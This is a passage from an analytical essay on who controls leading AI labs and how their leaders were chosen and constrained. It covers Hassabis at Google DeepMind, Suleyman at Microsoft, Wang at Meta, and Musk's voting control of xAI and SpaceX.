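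In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge after staff protested against an earlier defence contract. Hassabis defended the change in a post with another Google executive, James Manyika, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. In April 2026 Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing the deal. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at the laboratory for more than two years, resigned over it, and a group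 in London began trying to form a union.

Google has not published the 2014 terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they still applied or the Pentagon deal broke them. Hassabis may also have changed his mind about military work, since he signed the argument for dropping the pledge. But the staff who still believed in the original terms had no board or trust to appeal to.

### Why Hassabis got the combined laboratory

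Until 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. Brain, in California, had invented the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and it competed with DeepMind for computing power and credit. After ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's management, Pichai merged the two in April 2023 as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Jeff Dean, who had helped found Brain and was the obvious alternative, became chief scientist.

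Pichai explained the merger as a way to move faster, but he did not say why he preferred Hassabis to Dean. Hassabis had run a large laboratory as a separate organisation for thirteen years, and its results were famous outside the field. Dean was known for his engineering. Hassabis's standing may also have helped to keep DeepMind's researchers, who had more reason to fear the merger than Google Brain's did. No investors or outside candidates took part, so the choice depended on Pichai's opinion. The merger gave Hassabis a much bigger job and ended any practical separation between his laboratory and Google's products.

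### Whose results were they?

Much of Hassabis's authority comes from what DeepMind achieved. The laboratory's papers give a fairly clear idea of who did what.

| Result | Who led the work | Hassabis's credited part | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that learned Atari games, 2013 | Volodymyr Mnih is first author, Koray Kavukcuoglu second | Not among the seven authors | Small, and paid for before the sale |
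| AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | David Silver and Aja Huang are first authors | Last-named author | 48 of Google's specialised chips during the match |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, 2020 | John Jumper is first author | Led the research together with Jumper | 128 chip cores for about eleven days, for the final training |
| Gemini models, from 2023 | Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and later Noam Shazeer | Head of the laboratory | Unpublished, but far larger |

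AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is the best evidence of Hassabis's ability as a leader. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, and finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. DeepMind predicted more than 200 million shapes and released them for free. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins.

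A well-funded university could have afforded the final training run for AlphaFold 2, so Google's computing budget doesn't explain its success. Google's money did pay for salaries and for years of experiments that didn't work. DeepMind also depended on a public database of roughly 170,000 protein structures, which scientists elsewhere had worked out over decades.

Jumper and his team designed the system. Hassabis chose the problem, decided that a company known for games should spend years on it, and kept the team together until it succeeded. That is a rare achievement of leadership, but not a technical one in the sense used here. His share in the Atari program was even smaller. In his August 2026 message to staff, Pichai credited that line of work to Kavukcuoglu.

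Hassabis's contribution to Gemini is much harder to separate from the company's. Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors late in 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. Nolan reported that by August 2026 Google's best released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. Hassabis was chief executive throughout, so his leadership alone can't explain both the rise and the fall.

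### August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai and Hassabis presented the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* as something they had long discussed. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over daily operations to concentrate on "the big picture" because he felt that AGI was close. Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

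Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan a less flattering explanation, that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google had promised its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July and still had not released the model in August. The engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding, which had become the most valuable use of AI models. Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, and Jumper had left for Anthropic the same week.

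Some of the criticism was personal. One engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini team's part of the office, and compared him unfavourably with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI. A former employee called him "known but not seen" and compared him unfavourably with Dario Amodei. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, visited Mountain View regularly and worked across both time zones. It denied that power was moving to California and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Four anonymous sources in a laboratory of thousands are too few to show how good a manager he was, but the complaint fits the public image Fortune (2026) described, in which he was "less of a corporate executive than a scientist-philosopher".

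The missed deadlines don't neatly explain the change either. According to Reuters, Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting directly to Pichai, while Kavukcuoglu remained DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis's message suggests the same, since he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". If so, Pichai promoted the man most directly responsible for the late model. He may have blamed the divided leadership more than either person, or wanted Gemini's leader closer to the teams that sell it.

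Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5% on the news, but the fall doesn't show what investors thought of losing Hassabis, because Dean's departure to start a new company became public within minutes of the announcement. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google said the two moves were unconnected.

### Suleyman at DeepMind

Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, which used its research in hospitals and in Google's own business. DeepMind said one project cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Another project was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. To test it, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, mainly because it had not properly told patients about this use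 of their records. The ruling was against the trust, but DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the health service and its rules were. Suleyman had set up a panel of outside reviewers for the health work, but it was disbanded after Google took over Streams in 2018.

In August 2019 Suleyman went on leave, and that December he moved to a policy and product job at Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2021 that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff. The companies confirmed an investigation and said he had been through training and no longer managed large teams. Suleyman accepted that he had driven people too hard and that his management had sometimes not been constructive, and he apologised unequivocally to those affected. He has conceded the substance of the complaints, but the findings are unpublished, so outsiders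 can't judge how serious each one was.

Suleyman lost his teams but kept a senior title at the parent company, which was about as good an outcome as an appointed manager could expect. Hassabis stayed in charge of DeepMind throughout.

### Inflection's funding and what became of it

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher who brought the technical achievements. Inflection raised $225 million in its first year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, from investors including Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. Its product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind and supportive. About a million people used Pi each day, far fewer than used ChatGPT, and Inflection had not found a way to earn enough from them to pay for ever larger models.

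When Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024, it also took on Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 or so employees. The press reported that Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models, and that investors got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive. Hoffman, a Microsoft director and co-founder of Inflection, said that all the investors would do well out of the deal.

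That September, the UK's competition authority decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could amount to a merger. It then cleared the deal, because Pi was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much.

Suleyman's business record at Inflection was weak, although he raised a great deal of money, attracted good researchers, and got his investors out at a small profit when the plan failed. Satya Nadella nevertheless told staff that he had admired Suleyman as a "visionary, product maker, and builder of pioneering teams". As an investor, Microsoft had been able to examine the company closely, and the complaints from DeepMind had been public for three years. Nadella was also getting a working team, and hiring its leader was probably the easiest way to recruit the rest.

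### A shrinking remit at Microsoft

Nadella put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which ran the consumer version of Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. In November 2025 Microsoft added a team to work on "superintelligence", AI that outperforms people, and Suleyman led that as well. Four months later, Jacob Andreou took over Copilot, and the superintelligence team became Suleyman's main job.

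Copilot was not doing well by then. GeekWire cited estimates that Copilot had a low single-digit share of chatbot use worldwide. It also noted that only about 3% of Microsoft's office software customers paid for the business version, but Suleyman had not been responsible for that product. Fortune (2026) pointed to customers' confusion over the more than a dozen Copilots that Microsoft had offered at one time.

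Suleyman told staff that he had been working on the reorganisation with other leaders for a while and that it let him focus entirely on building models. Andreou would report to Nadella, with a secondary "dotted line" to Suleyman. Microsoft announced the change as Google had announced Hassabis's, in two friendly messages, one from the superior and one from the man whose job was shrinking, and such messages are poor evidence of who wanted the change.

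The new job was smaller, but it may have been more important to the company. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI's models and later on Anthropic's too, and having its own would make it less dependent on both. Nadella wanted Suleyman to deliver better test results, lower costs for running AI, and research that advanced the frontier. Suleyman promised world-class models over the next five years and said that, with the computing plan agreed, he had everything he needed, so it would be hard for him to blame a shortage of chips if he fell short.

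Suleyman's former products kept growing under other leaders. By June Andreou oversaw 11,000 people (Constantin, 2026, *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*). In October Ryan Roslansky, who ran Microsoft's office software, announced his departure. Three executives would now report to Andreou or to Charles Lamanna, who runs the platform behind Copilot, and none to Suleyman (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*).

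In November 2026 his division released seven models, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026) still named him as the division's head. Microsoft said that its new coding model, MAI Code 2, reached 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the cost, and 96% of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost. Gerke (2026), in *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic*, cautioned that the company had chosen the tests and that the figures might not hold for other tasks. If they do hold, Suleyman has made good progress on cost, but his best coding model still trails the models he is supposed to catch.

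### What a superior can judge, and who can remove them

Founders with enough votes can decide for themselves how much a missed deadline matters, but for division heads like Hassabis and Suleyman, the chief executive decides. Pichai could compare Gemini's promised dates with its actual ones, and Nadella could see how many people used Copilot. Both had internal figures that outside shareholders don't see, and could act on them within weeks without a shareholder vote.

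A division head also has fewer people to persuade. Hassabis once had to win over Thiel, Musk and Tallinn, though the company could have survived a refusal from any one of them. Since 2014 his position has depended mainly on Google's chief executive, and Suleyman's has depended on Nadella since 2024. This makes appointed leaders easier to correct, provided their superior wants the right things. Alphabet and Microsoft are ordinary corporations with no public purpose in their charters, so a superior could replace a cautious division head for being slow. Neither company has to explain such a decision to the public. The official messages about both 2026 reorganisations contained only praise.

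Pichai can remove Hassabis from his posts at Google DeepMind and Alphabet, and he can dismiss Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis's role as chair is advisory, as Pichai described it, and doesn't put him at the head of a board that could overrule Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis has somewhat more independence at Isomorphic Labs, which has outside investors and raised $2.1 billion in May in a round led by Thrive Capital, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He will eventually face a clearer test there than at Google, which is whether the company's drugs work in patients.

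Nadella can dismiss Suleyman. Nadella also chairs Microsoft's board, but shareholders could in principle vote out the directors who support him, because each share carries one vote and he owns only a tiny fraction of them. Alphabet's other shareholders can't do this, because Page and Brin hold supervoting shares that give them just over half of the votes. Brin, whom a DeepMind engineer saw working hard on Gemini, can therefore decide with Page who sits on the board that employs Pichai.

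## Meta and xAI: one shareholder chooses

Larry Page and Sergey Brin leave Sundar Pichai to run Google, but at Meta and xAI the chief executive holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined if they try to replace them. In 2025 Zuckerberg put a man in charge of Meta's AI work who had never run a laboratory that trained leading models. Musk raised billions for xAI on the strength of his other companies and merged it into SpaceX. He then listed SpaceX under a charter that lets nobody else dismiss him.

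### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. In 2025 they gave him about 61% of the votes on about 13% of the stock, and he needs only 9.1% of the stock to keep a majority. The Reuters reporters Echo Wang and Isla Binnie write that other early investors also held supervoting shares when the company, then called Facebook, listed in 2012, and that voting power became concentrated as they sold. A Class B share generally becomes an ordinary one when its owner sells it, so each sale raised Zuckerberg's share of the votes without him buying more stock.

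Meta's board can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then elect new directors who would bring him back. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and his votes have defeated the proposal each time. These shareholders have some influence through the share price. Between 2020 and 2024 Meta lost more than $60 billion on virtual and augmented reality, which many investors wanted him to scale back. After the shares collapsed in 2022, he cut more than 20,000 jobs within months but kept the project going.

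### Why Zuckerberg chose Alexandr Wang

Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Scale's main business is data labelling, which means paying contractors to write, rate and correct the examples AI models learn from. Goldman (2025) called the appointment a bold bid for relevance in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*.

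Meta's stake in Scale AI came without votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so Meta did not gain control of the company. In a statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*, Meta mentioned two benefits, closer work on data and Wang joining Meta. Wang received more than $5 billion in cash and equity from the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). On 30 June Zuckerberg grouped Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. In a memo to staff, he called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation".

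Wang started Scale in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His customers came to include Google and OpenAI, so he knew a lot about the data that Meta's rivals were buying. According to Bloomberg, he networked so much that Sam Altman, once his roommate, jokingly told him to tone it down. A former Scale manager told Fortune (2025) that Wang was "a great recruiter, a really savvy commercial person", and one of perhaps a handful of people worth betting on to build such a team. The same manager added, "Who knows if it'll work out?" Wang's record was in business. Scale supplied data for other companies' models, and he had no research achievement comparable to Demis Hassabis's or Dario Amodei's.

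Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, cites Scale's growth under him to a valuation of nearly $29 billion. But Meta set that price itself when it bought its stake in Scale. Investors had valued the company at just under $14 billion a year earlier, so about half of the figure reflects what Zuckerberg was willing to pay and isn't independent evidence that he chose well.

Zuckerberg had direct knowledge of Wang, because Meta had been a customer of Scale since 2019. He also tried to hire people with the expertise that Wang lacked. Meta offered some researchers at other companies as much as $100 million, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the new laboratory's chief scientist. Wang's job was therefore to recruit people who knew more about research than he did, get them what they needed and settle their disagreements. His experience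 at Scale was more relevant to that job than to designing a model.

### LeCun's criticism and the replies

Yann LeCun had led research at Facebook since December 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. After the reorganisation he reported to Wang instead of Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he planned to leave and start his own company. He explained his reasons to the Financial Times in an interview that The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarised in January 2026.

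LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He said Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but had no experience of how research is done or of what would attract or repel a researcher. His assessment fits the public record, and he had seen many research managers. Outsiders can also check it, because a head of research who repels researchers will lose them. LeCun expected many more people to leave Meta.

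His second complaint was that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different tests to improve its published scores, so that the results were "fudged a little bit". Wang had no part in this, because he joined Meta two months after Llama 4 came out. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he probably knew about the tests from colleagues. When the criticism first appeared in April 2025, the head of Meta's generative AI team, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a different accusation, that the team had trained the models on the test questions.

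According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was so upset that he lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If LeCun is right, the managers below Zuckerberg bore the consequences of the failure, although Zuckerberg had set the company's AI strategy and approved its spending. No one could sideline him.

LeCun also disagreed with Meta's new leaders about the science. He thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and said the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) describes this as the main issue in the dispute. LeCun was by then trying to prove an alternative at his own company, which gave him a commercial reason to say that Meta had taken the wrong path, though he had held the view for years before he had a commercial interest in it.

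"You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," LeCun said of the new reporting line. Ngo (2026) reported in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* that Wang was briefly LeCun's superior but did not direct his work, so LeCun seems to have objected to the arrangement rather than to any particular order. Wang replied on the Core Memory podcast in May, calling the tensions between AI leaders "unfortunate". He said that he had since met LeCun and hoped the animosities would cool (*Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill*, Techflie, 2026).

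### What Muse can show about Wang

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's organisation, in April 2026, ten months after he arrived. The hosts of Core Memory, who had the first interview with him since his move, said he had been in hiding and working non-stop, and that he did his best to convince them that Meta could catch up. In May, Wang, Meta's AI chief, was not claiming that it already had.

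Independent evidence is more favorable to Meta. By August, its best model ranked above Google's best released model on the Artificial Analysis index that Nolan cited. A year earlier, Meta had been trying to recover from Llama 4, though Google's delays also helped Meta rank higher.

Wang deserves some credit for the recovery, but nobody outside Meta can say how much. Zuckerberg provided the money, and Zhao and the other researchers brought methods and experience from rival laboratories. Another manager with the same budget might have done as well. One release is too little evidence to separate their contributions, though a run of good releases under the same team would make luck a less likely explanation. Model rankings also don't measure how well Wang judges risk, which matters more as the models become more capable. Zuckerberg knows much more than outsiders, including which researchers are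 leaving and why, and he can dismiss Wang at any time.

### What xAI's investors relied on

Musk, who had failed to win control of OpenAI in 2017, founded xAI in 2023. By then he had made Tesla the world's most valuable carmaker, and SpaceX had become the first company to land and reuse the boosters of orbital rockets. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, when its Grok chatbot was about six months old, another $6 billion that December, and $20 billion in January 2026. When its first investors put in money, xAI had a capable founding team but few customers and little revenue, so they must have relied heavily on their judgment of Musk.

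His record at Tesla and SpaceX, which build quickly and at great expense, was most useful to xAI in construction. In 2024 the company set up a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months, much faster than usual. His record helped less with research, because researchers with good offers elsewhere don't have to put up with a demanding boss, and xAI had trouble keeping them.

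xAI also began with a legal duty that Musk later dropped. It was a public benefit corporation when he founded it, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

### Eleven co-founders leave

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders, most of them researchers from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and the University of Toronto. Their own announcements and press reports give these dates:

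| When | Co-founders who left | Remaining, besides Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kyle Kosic | 10 |
| 2025 | Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin | 8 |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | 7 |
| February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba, Toby Pohlen | 4 |
| March 2026 | Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | 0 |

Their reasons for leaving varied. Kosic went back to OpenAI, Babuschkin left to start an investment firm, and Yang stepped back because of illness. Musk said in February that he had reorganised the company to work faster and had parted ways with some people, so he may have pushed out some of those who left that month. But seven departures in two months, straight after a merger, are unlikely to be a coincidence. xAI compares poorly with Anthropic, which has kept all seven of its founders for more than five years.

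In March Musk wrote on social media that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). He had run the company from the start, so he was describing the failure of an organisation he had designed. A chief executive with an independent board would have had to explain that failure to people who could replace him.

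The losses did not ruin xAI's models, at least at first. xAI too ranked above Google on the Artificial Analysis index in August. Its computing power and remaining staff may have made up for the founders' departure, or the models may still have benefited from their earlier work. Musk's supporters could fairly say that he has often replaced senior people at Tesla and SpaceX and succeeded anyway.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

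xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025. SpaceX then bought xAI in a deal that took effect on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg put xAI's value in the deal at $250 billion, and press reports put the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received roughly a fifth of it. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. SpaceX's accounts treat the merger as a transaction between companies under common control, and SpaceX had no public shareholders who could object to the price.

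The price mattered to anyone who later bought SpaceX shares, because most of xAI's remaining co-founders left within weeks. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the prospectus omitted these departures and Musk's remark about rebuilding. It thought SpaceX might have needed to test whether xAI's assets had lost value. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors against buying them. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX did not immediately respond.

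SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Fortune (2026) calculated beforehand that the company had already committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds to buying radio spectrum and repaying debt held by X Corp, xAI investors and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. That left less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. Valor's loans may have been on fair terms, but its head, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director and was hardly independent when the board considered how to use the money.

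### The clause that protects Musk

SpaceX's charter protects Musk more than Meta's shares protect Zuckerberg, because it doesn't let the directors dismiss him. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the shares began trading, only the holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk owns more than 90% of them. Public shareholders own Class A shares and cannot vote on his removal.

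The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters that such a provision "is not common", because controlling shareholders usually rely on their power to replace the board.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together on the other seats, and Musk has enough votes to decide those too. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in CII (2026) that the 51% right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists.

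Reported figures for Musk's share of the votes range from 79% to 85% because they count different things. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) gives 85%. *Letter to SpaceX re* (2026), by the New York and California pension officials Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, gives 79%. The final prospectus of 12 June gives 82.4%, according to Orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that sets out the terms on the prospectus's cover.

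| Musk's share of votes | Where the figure comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 79% | Levine and colleagues | Press reports before SpaceX published its filing |
| 85.1% | SpaceX's 3 June filing | Before the share sale, including shares he could buy with options |
| 84.4% | SpaceX's 3 June filing | After the sale, including those options |
| 82.4% | Final prospectus | After the sale, without the options |
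| 82.3% | Final prospectus | The same, once underwriters had bought all the extra shares on offer |

The last figure is the best one for the listed company, because SpaceX announced that the underwriters had bought all the extra shares.

Musk can already vote with 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that become fully his only if SpaceX meets certain targets. These shares carry about a fifth of all the company's votes. They match an award that Levine and colleagues describe from press reports. Most of the award depends on SpaceX reaching a value of $7.5 trillion and establishing a colony of a million people on Mars, and the rest depends on other valuation targets and data centres in space. Without these shares, Musk would still have about 78% of the votes.

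Musk could also sell most of his stake without anyone else gaining the power to dismiss him. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, and any that he sold would turn into Class A shares. He would need to keep only slightly more than 477 million, or about 3.6% of all SpaceX's shares, to hold a majority of Class B. He would lose control of the minority of board seats on which all shareholders vote, but he would still elect most of the board. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the listing.

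Regulators and courts could still force Musk out. In 2018 the SEC charged him with misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. To settle the case, he paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years. A regulator can do this only when it believes someone has broken the law, not because he manages badly.

SpaceX has also made it difficult for shareholders to sue. A shareholder, or a group acting together, needs 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue the directors on the company's behalf. Levine and colleagues thought that probably only Musk could meet that threshold. According to SpaceX's filing, funds linked to Gracias hold almost 4%, but he sits on the board and seems very unlikely to lead a lawsuit against it. Investors also give up class actions and jury trials, and disputes that the company's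 chosen Texas courts can't hear may go to private arbitration. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’*, quotes a class-action lawyer who called arbitration "a rigged fight", though such lawyers make money from the lawsuits that arbitration prevents.

### What Bebchuk and the pension officials objected to

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel assume for the sake of argument that Musk is the best person to run SpaceX, and try to show that this doesn't justify the company's share structure.

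Critics argue that someone who is good at making a company more valuable won't necessarily divide the gains fairly. SpaceX's charter lets Musk keep for himself business opportunities that someone offers to the company. He could also approve large pay awards, or sell himself SpaceX's assets cheaply. The xAI merger raised this concern in practice, because Musk was on both sides of the deal. That doesn't prove he took an unfair share. He owned large parts of both companies, so if one had overpaid for the other, he would also have lost money through his stake in the buyer.

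Bebchuk and Kastiel also doubt that Musk will always be the right choice. He was 54 when they wrote, and the charter would protect him equally at 74 or 84. If he died or lost his abilities, they expected control to pass to his heirs or to the people who manage his trusts, whom the prospectus doesn't identify. Studying Musk's career won't help investors judge an unnamed successor.

Their point about incentives is closely related to the 3.6% calculation. A leader who owns nearly half of a company loses a lot when it does badly. He would lose much less if he had sold most of his shares, and at SpaceX he could sell that many and still keep control.

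Their last objection is that Musk owes SpaceX no particular amount of his time. He spent long periods away from Tesla while buying Twitter and working for the US government. SpaceX admits in its filing that he does not give it his full time and attention, but it also calls him critical to its strategy and says that replacing him could be slow and uncertain. This is an extreme case of key-person dependence, and SpaceX has no insurance against losing him. His outside activities have already cost the company money. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*, Brazil's supreme court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, during his 2024 dispute with a Brazilian judge over accounts on X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, but it does now.

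Levine and colleagues represented pension funds with more than $1 trillion. They wrote to Musk on 13 May, a week before SpaceX published its prospectus, and asked for equal votes or an end to the supervoting shares within seven years. They also wanted a majority of independent directors, separate people as chairman and chief executive, no compulsory arbitration and no 3% threshold for lawsuits. They asked that independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approve any large deal with Musk's other companies, and that SpaceX drop the rule that made Musk's removal depend on his own consent. Tully checked the filing when it appeared and found that it still contained every provision they had criticised.

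In their letter, the officials cited Musk's own record, including the 2018 case and a March 2026 jury verdict that he had defrauded Twitter shareholders, which he is trying to overturn. They also cited the SEC's claim that he disclosed his growing stake in Twitter too late. A trust of his proposed to settle that claim for $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. A Delaware judge had cancelled his Tesla pay award because the process was unfair. The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025, ruling that complete cancellation was the wrong remedy without deciding whether the process had been fair. The officials concluded that ordinary shareholder protections were more necessary with Musk than with most chief executives.

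### The case for letting Musk keep control

Musk's defenders can point to how long his projects take. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and it needed years to make reusable boosters work. Shareholders who wanted quick profits might have stopped either effort. Musk told staff in 2013 that he was keeping SpaceX private because of the pressures on listed companies. Projects like data centres in orbit may also take many years to pay off. SpaceX's filing adds that its takeover defences should help it negotiate better terms with any potential buyer.

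This is a good argument for protecting a founder for some years, as the officials' proposed seven-year limit would have done. It is a weaker argument for a rule with no end date, or for one that, like SpaceX's, prevents even directors chosen by Musk from dismissing him. Musk seems to have accepted the general point at Tesla, which has only one class of share. On a Tesla earnings call, he said he wanted more ownership, but not so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

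The second defence is that investors agreed to the terms. SpaceX disclosed on the cover of its filing that Musk will control the outcome of shareholder votes, and warned elsewhere in it that the structure will "limit or preclude" other shareholders' influence. It still sold $75 billion of shares at the price it had hoped for. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* suggested that many investors might back the company regardless of the voting terms. People can reasonably decide to trust Musk with their own money, and those who didn't could invest elsewhere.

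But not everyone could. Many pension funds track an index, and Levine and colleagues expected these funds to have to hold SpaceX, so their savers would end up trusting Musk without having chosen to. Even willing buyers learned less from the prospectus about xAI than about the voting rules. Those who relied on it alone would not have known that most of xAI's co-founders had just left.

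## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, AMI Labs and DeepSeek: who paid and why

Investors in a young private laboratory often have little more to go on than a few conversations with its founder, whereas people who bought SpaceX shares could read a prospectus. Four laboratories founded since 2023 are useful to compare because their founders were known for different things. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun were celebrated scientists, Mira Murati had managed research and products at OpenAI, and Liang Wenfeng had made his money from a hedge fund.

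In the table, "est." marks figures and terms that come from unnamed people or from journalists' own calculations.

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines | AMI Labs | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's main record | Sutskever: research | Murati: management | LeCun: research | Liang: finance |
| First outside money | $1 billion, September 2024 | $2 billion, July 2025 | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $7.4 billion, June 2026, including about $3 billion from Liang (est.) |
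| Valuation then | $5 billion (est.) | $12 billion | $3.5 billion before the new money | Over $50 billion (est.) |
| What existed then | About ten staff and a research plan | A team but no product | About a dozen staff and earlier research papers | Several released models |
| Latest valuation | $32 billion, April 2025 (est.) | $40 billion before new money, in a round still open in November 2026 (est.) | No later figure | $86 billion to $92 billion, November 2026 (est.) |
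| Control | Terms unpublished | Murati can outvote the rest of the board (est.) | Terms unpublished | Liang owns about 67% and manages the investors' partnership |

### Safe Superintelligence

As a graduate student in Toronto, Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. Given five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for its closest competitor, and the result persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. He later worked at Google and led research at OpenAI. His record as a manager was thinner, as he had never run a company, and after voting to dismiss Altman in 2023 he changed sides within three days.

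Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who became chief executive. Gross had sold a search company to Apple, worked on AI there and invested in many start-ups. The three said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was ready.

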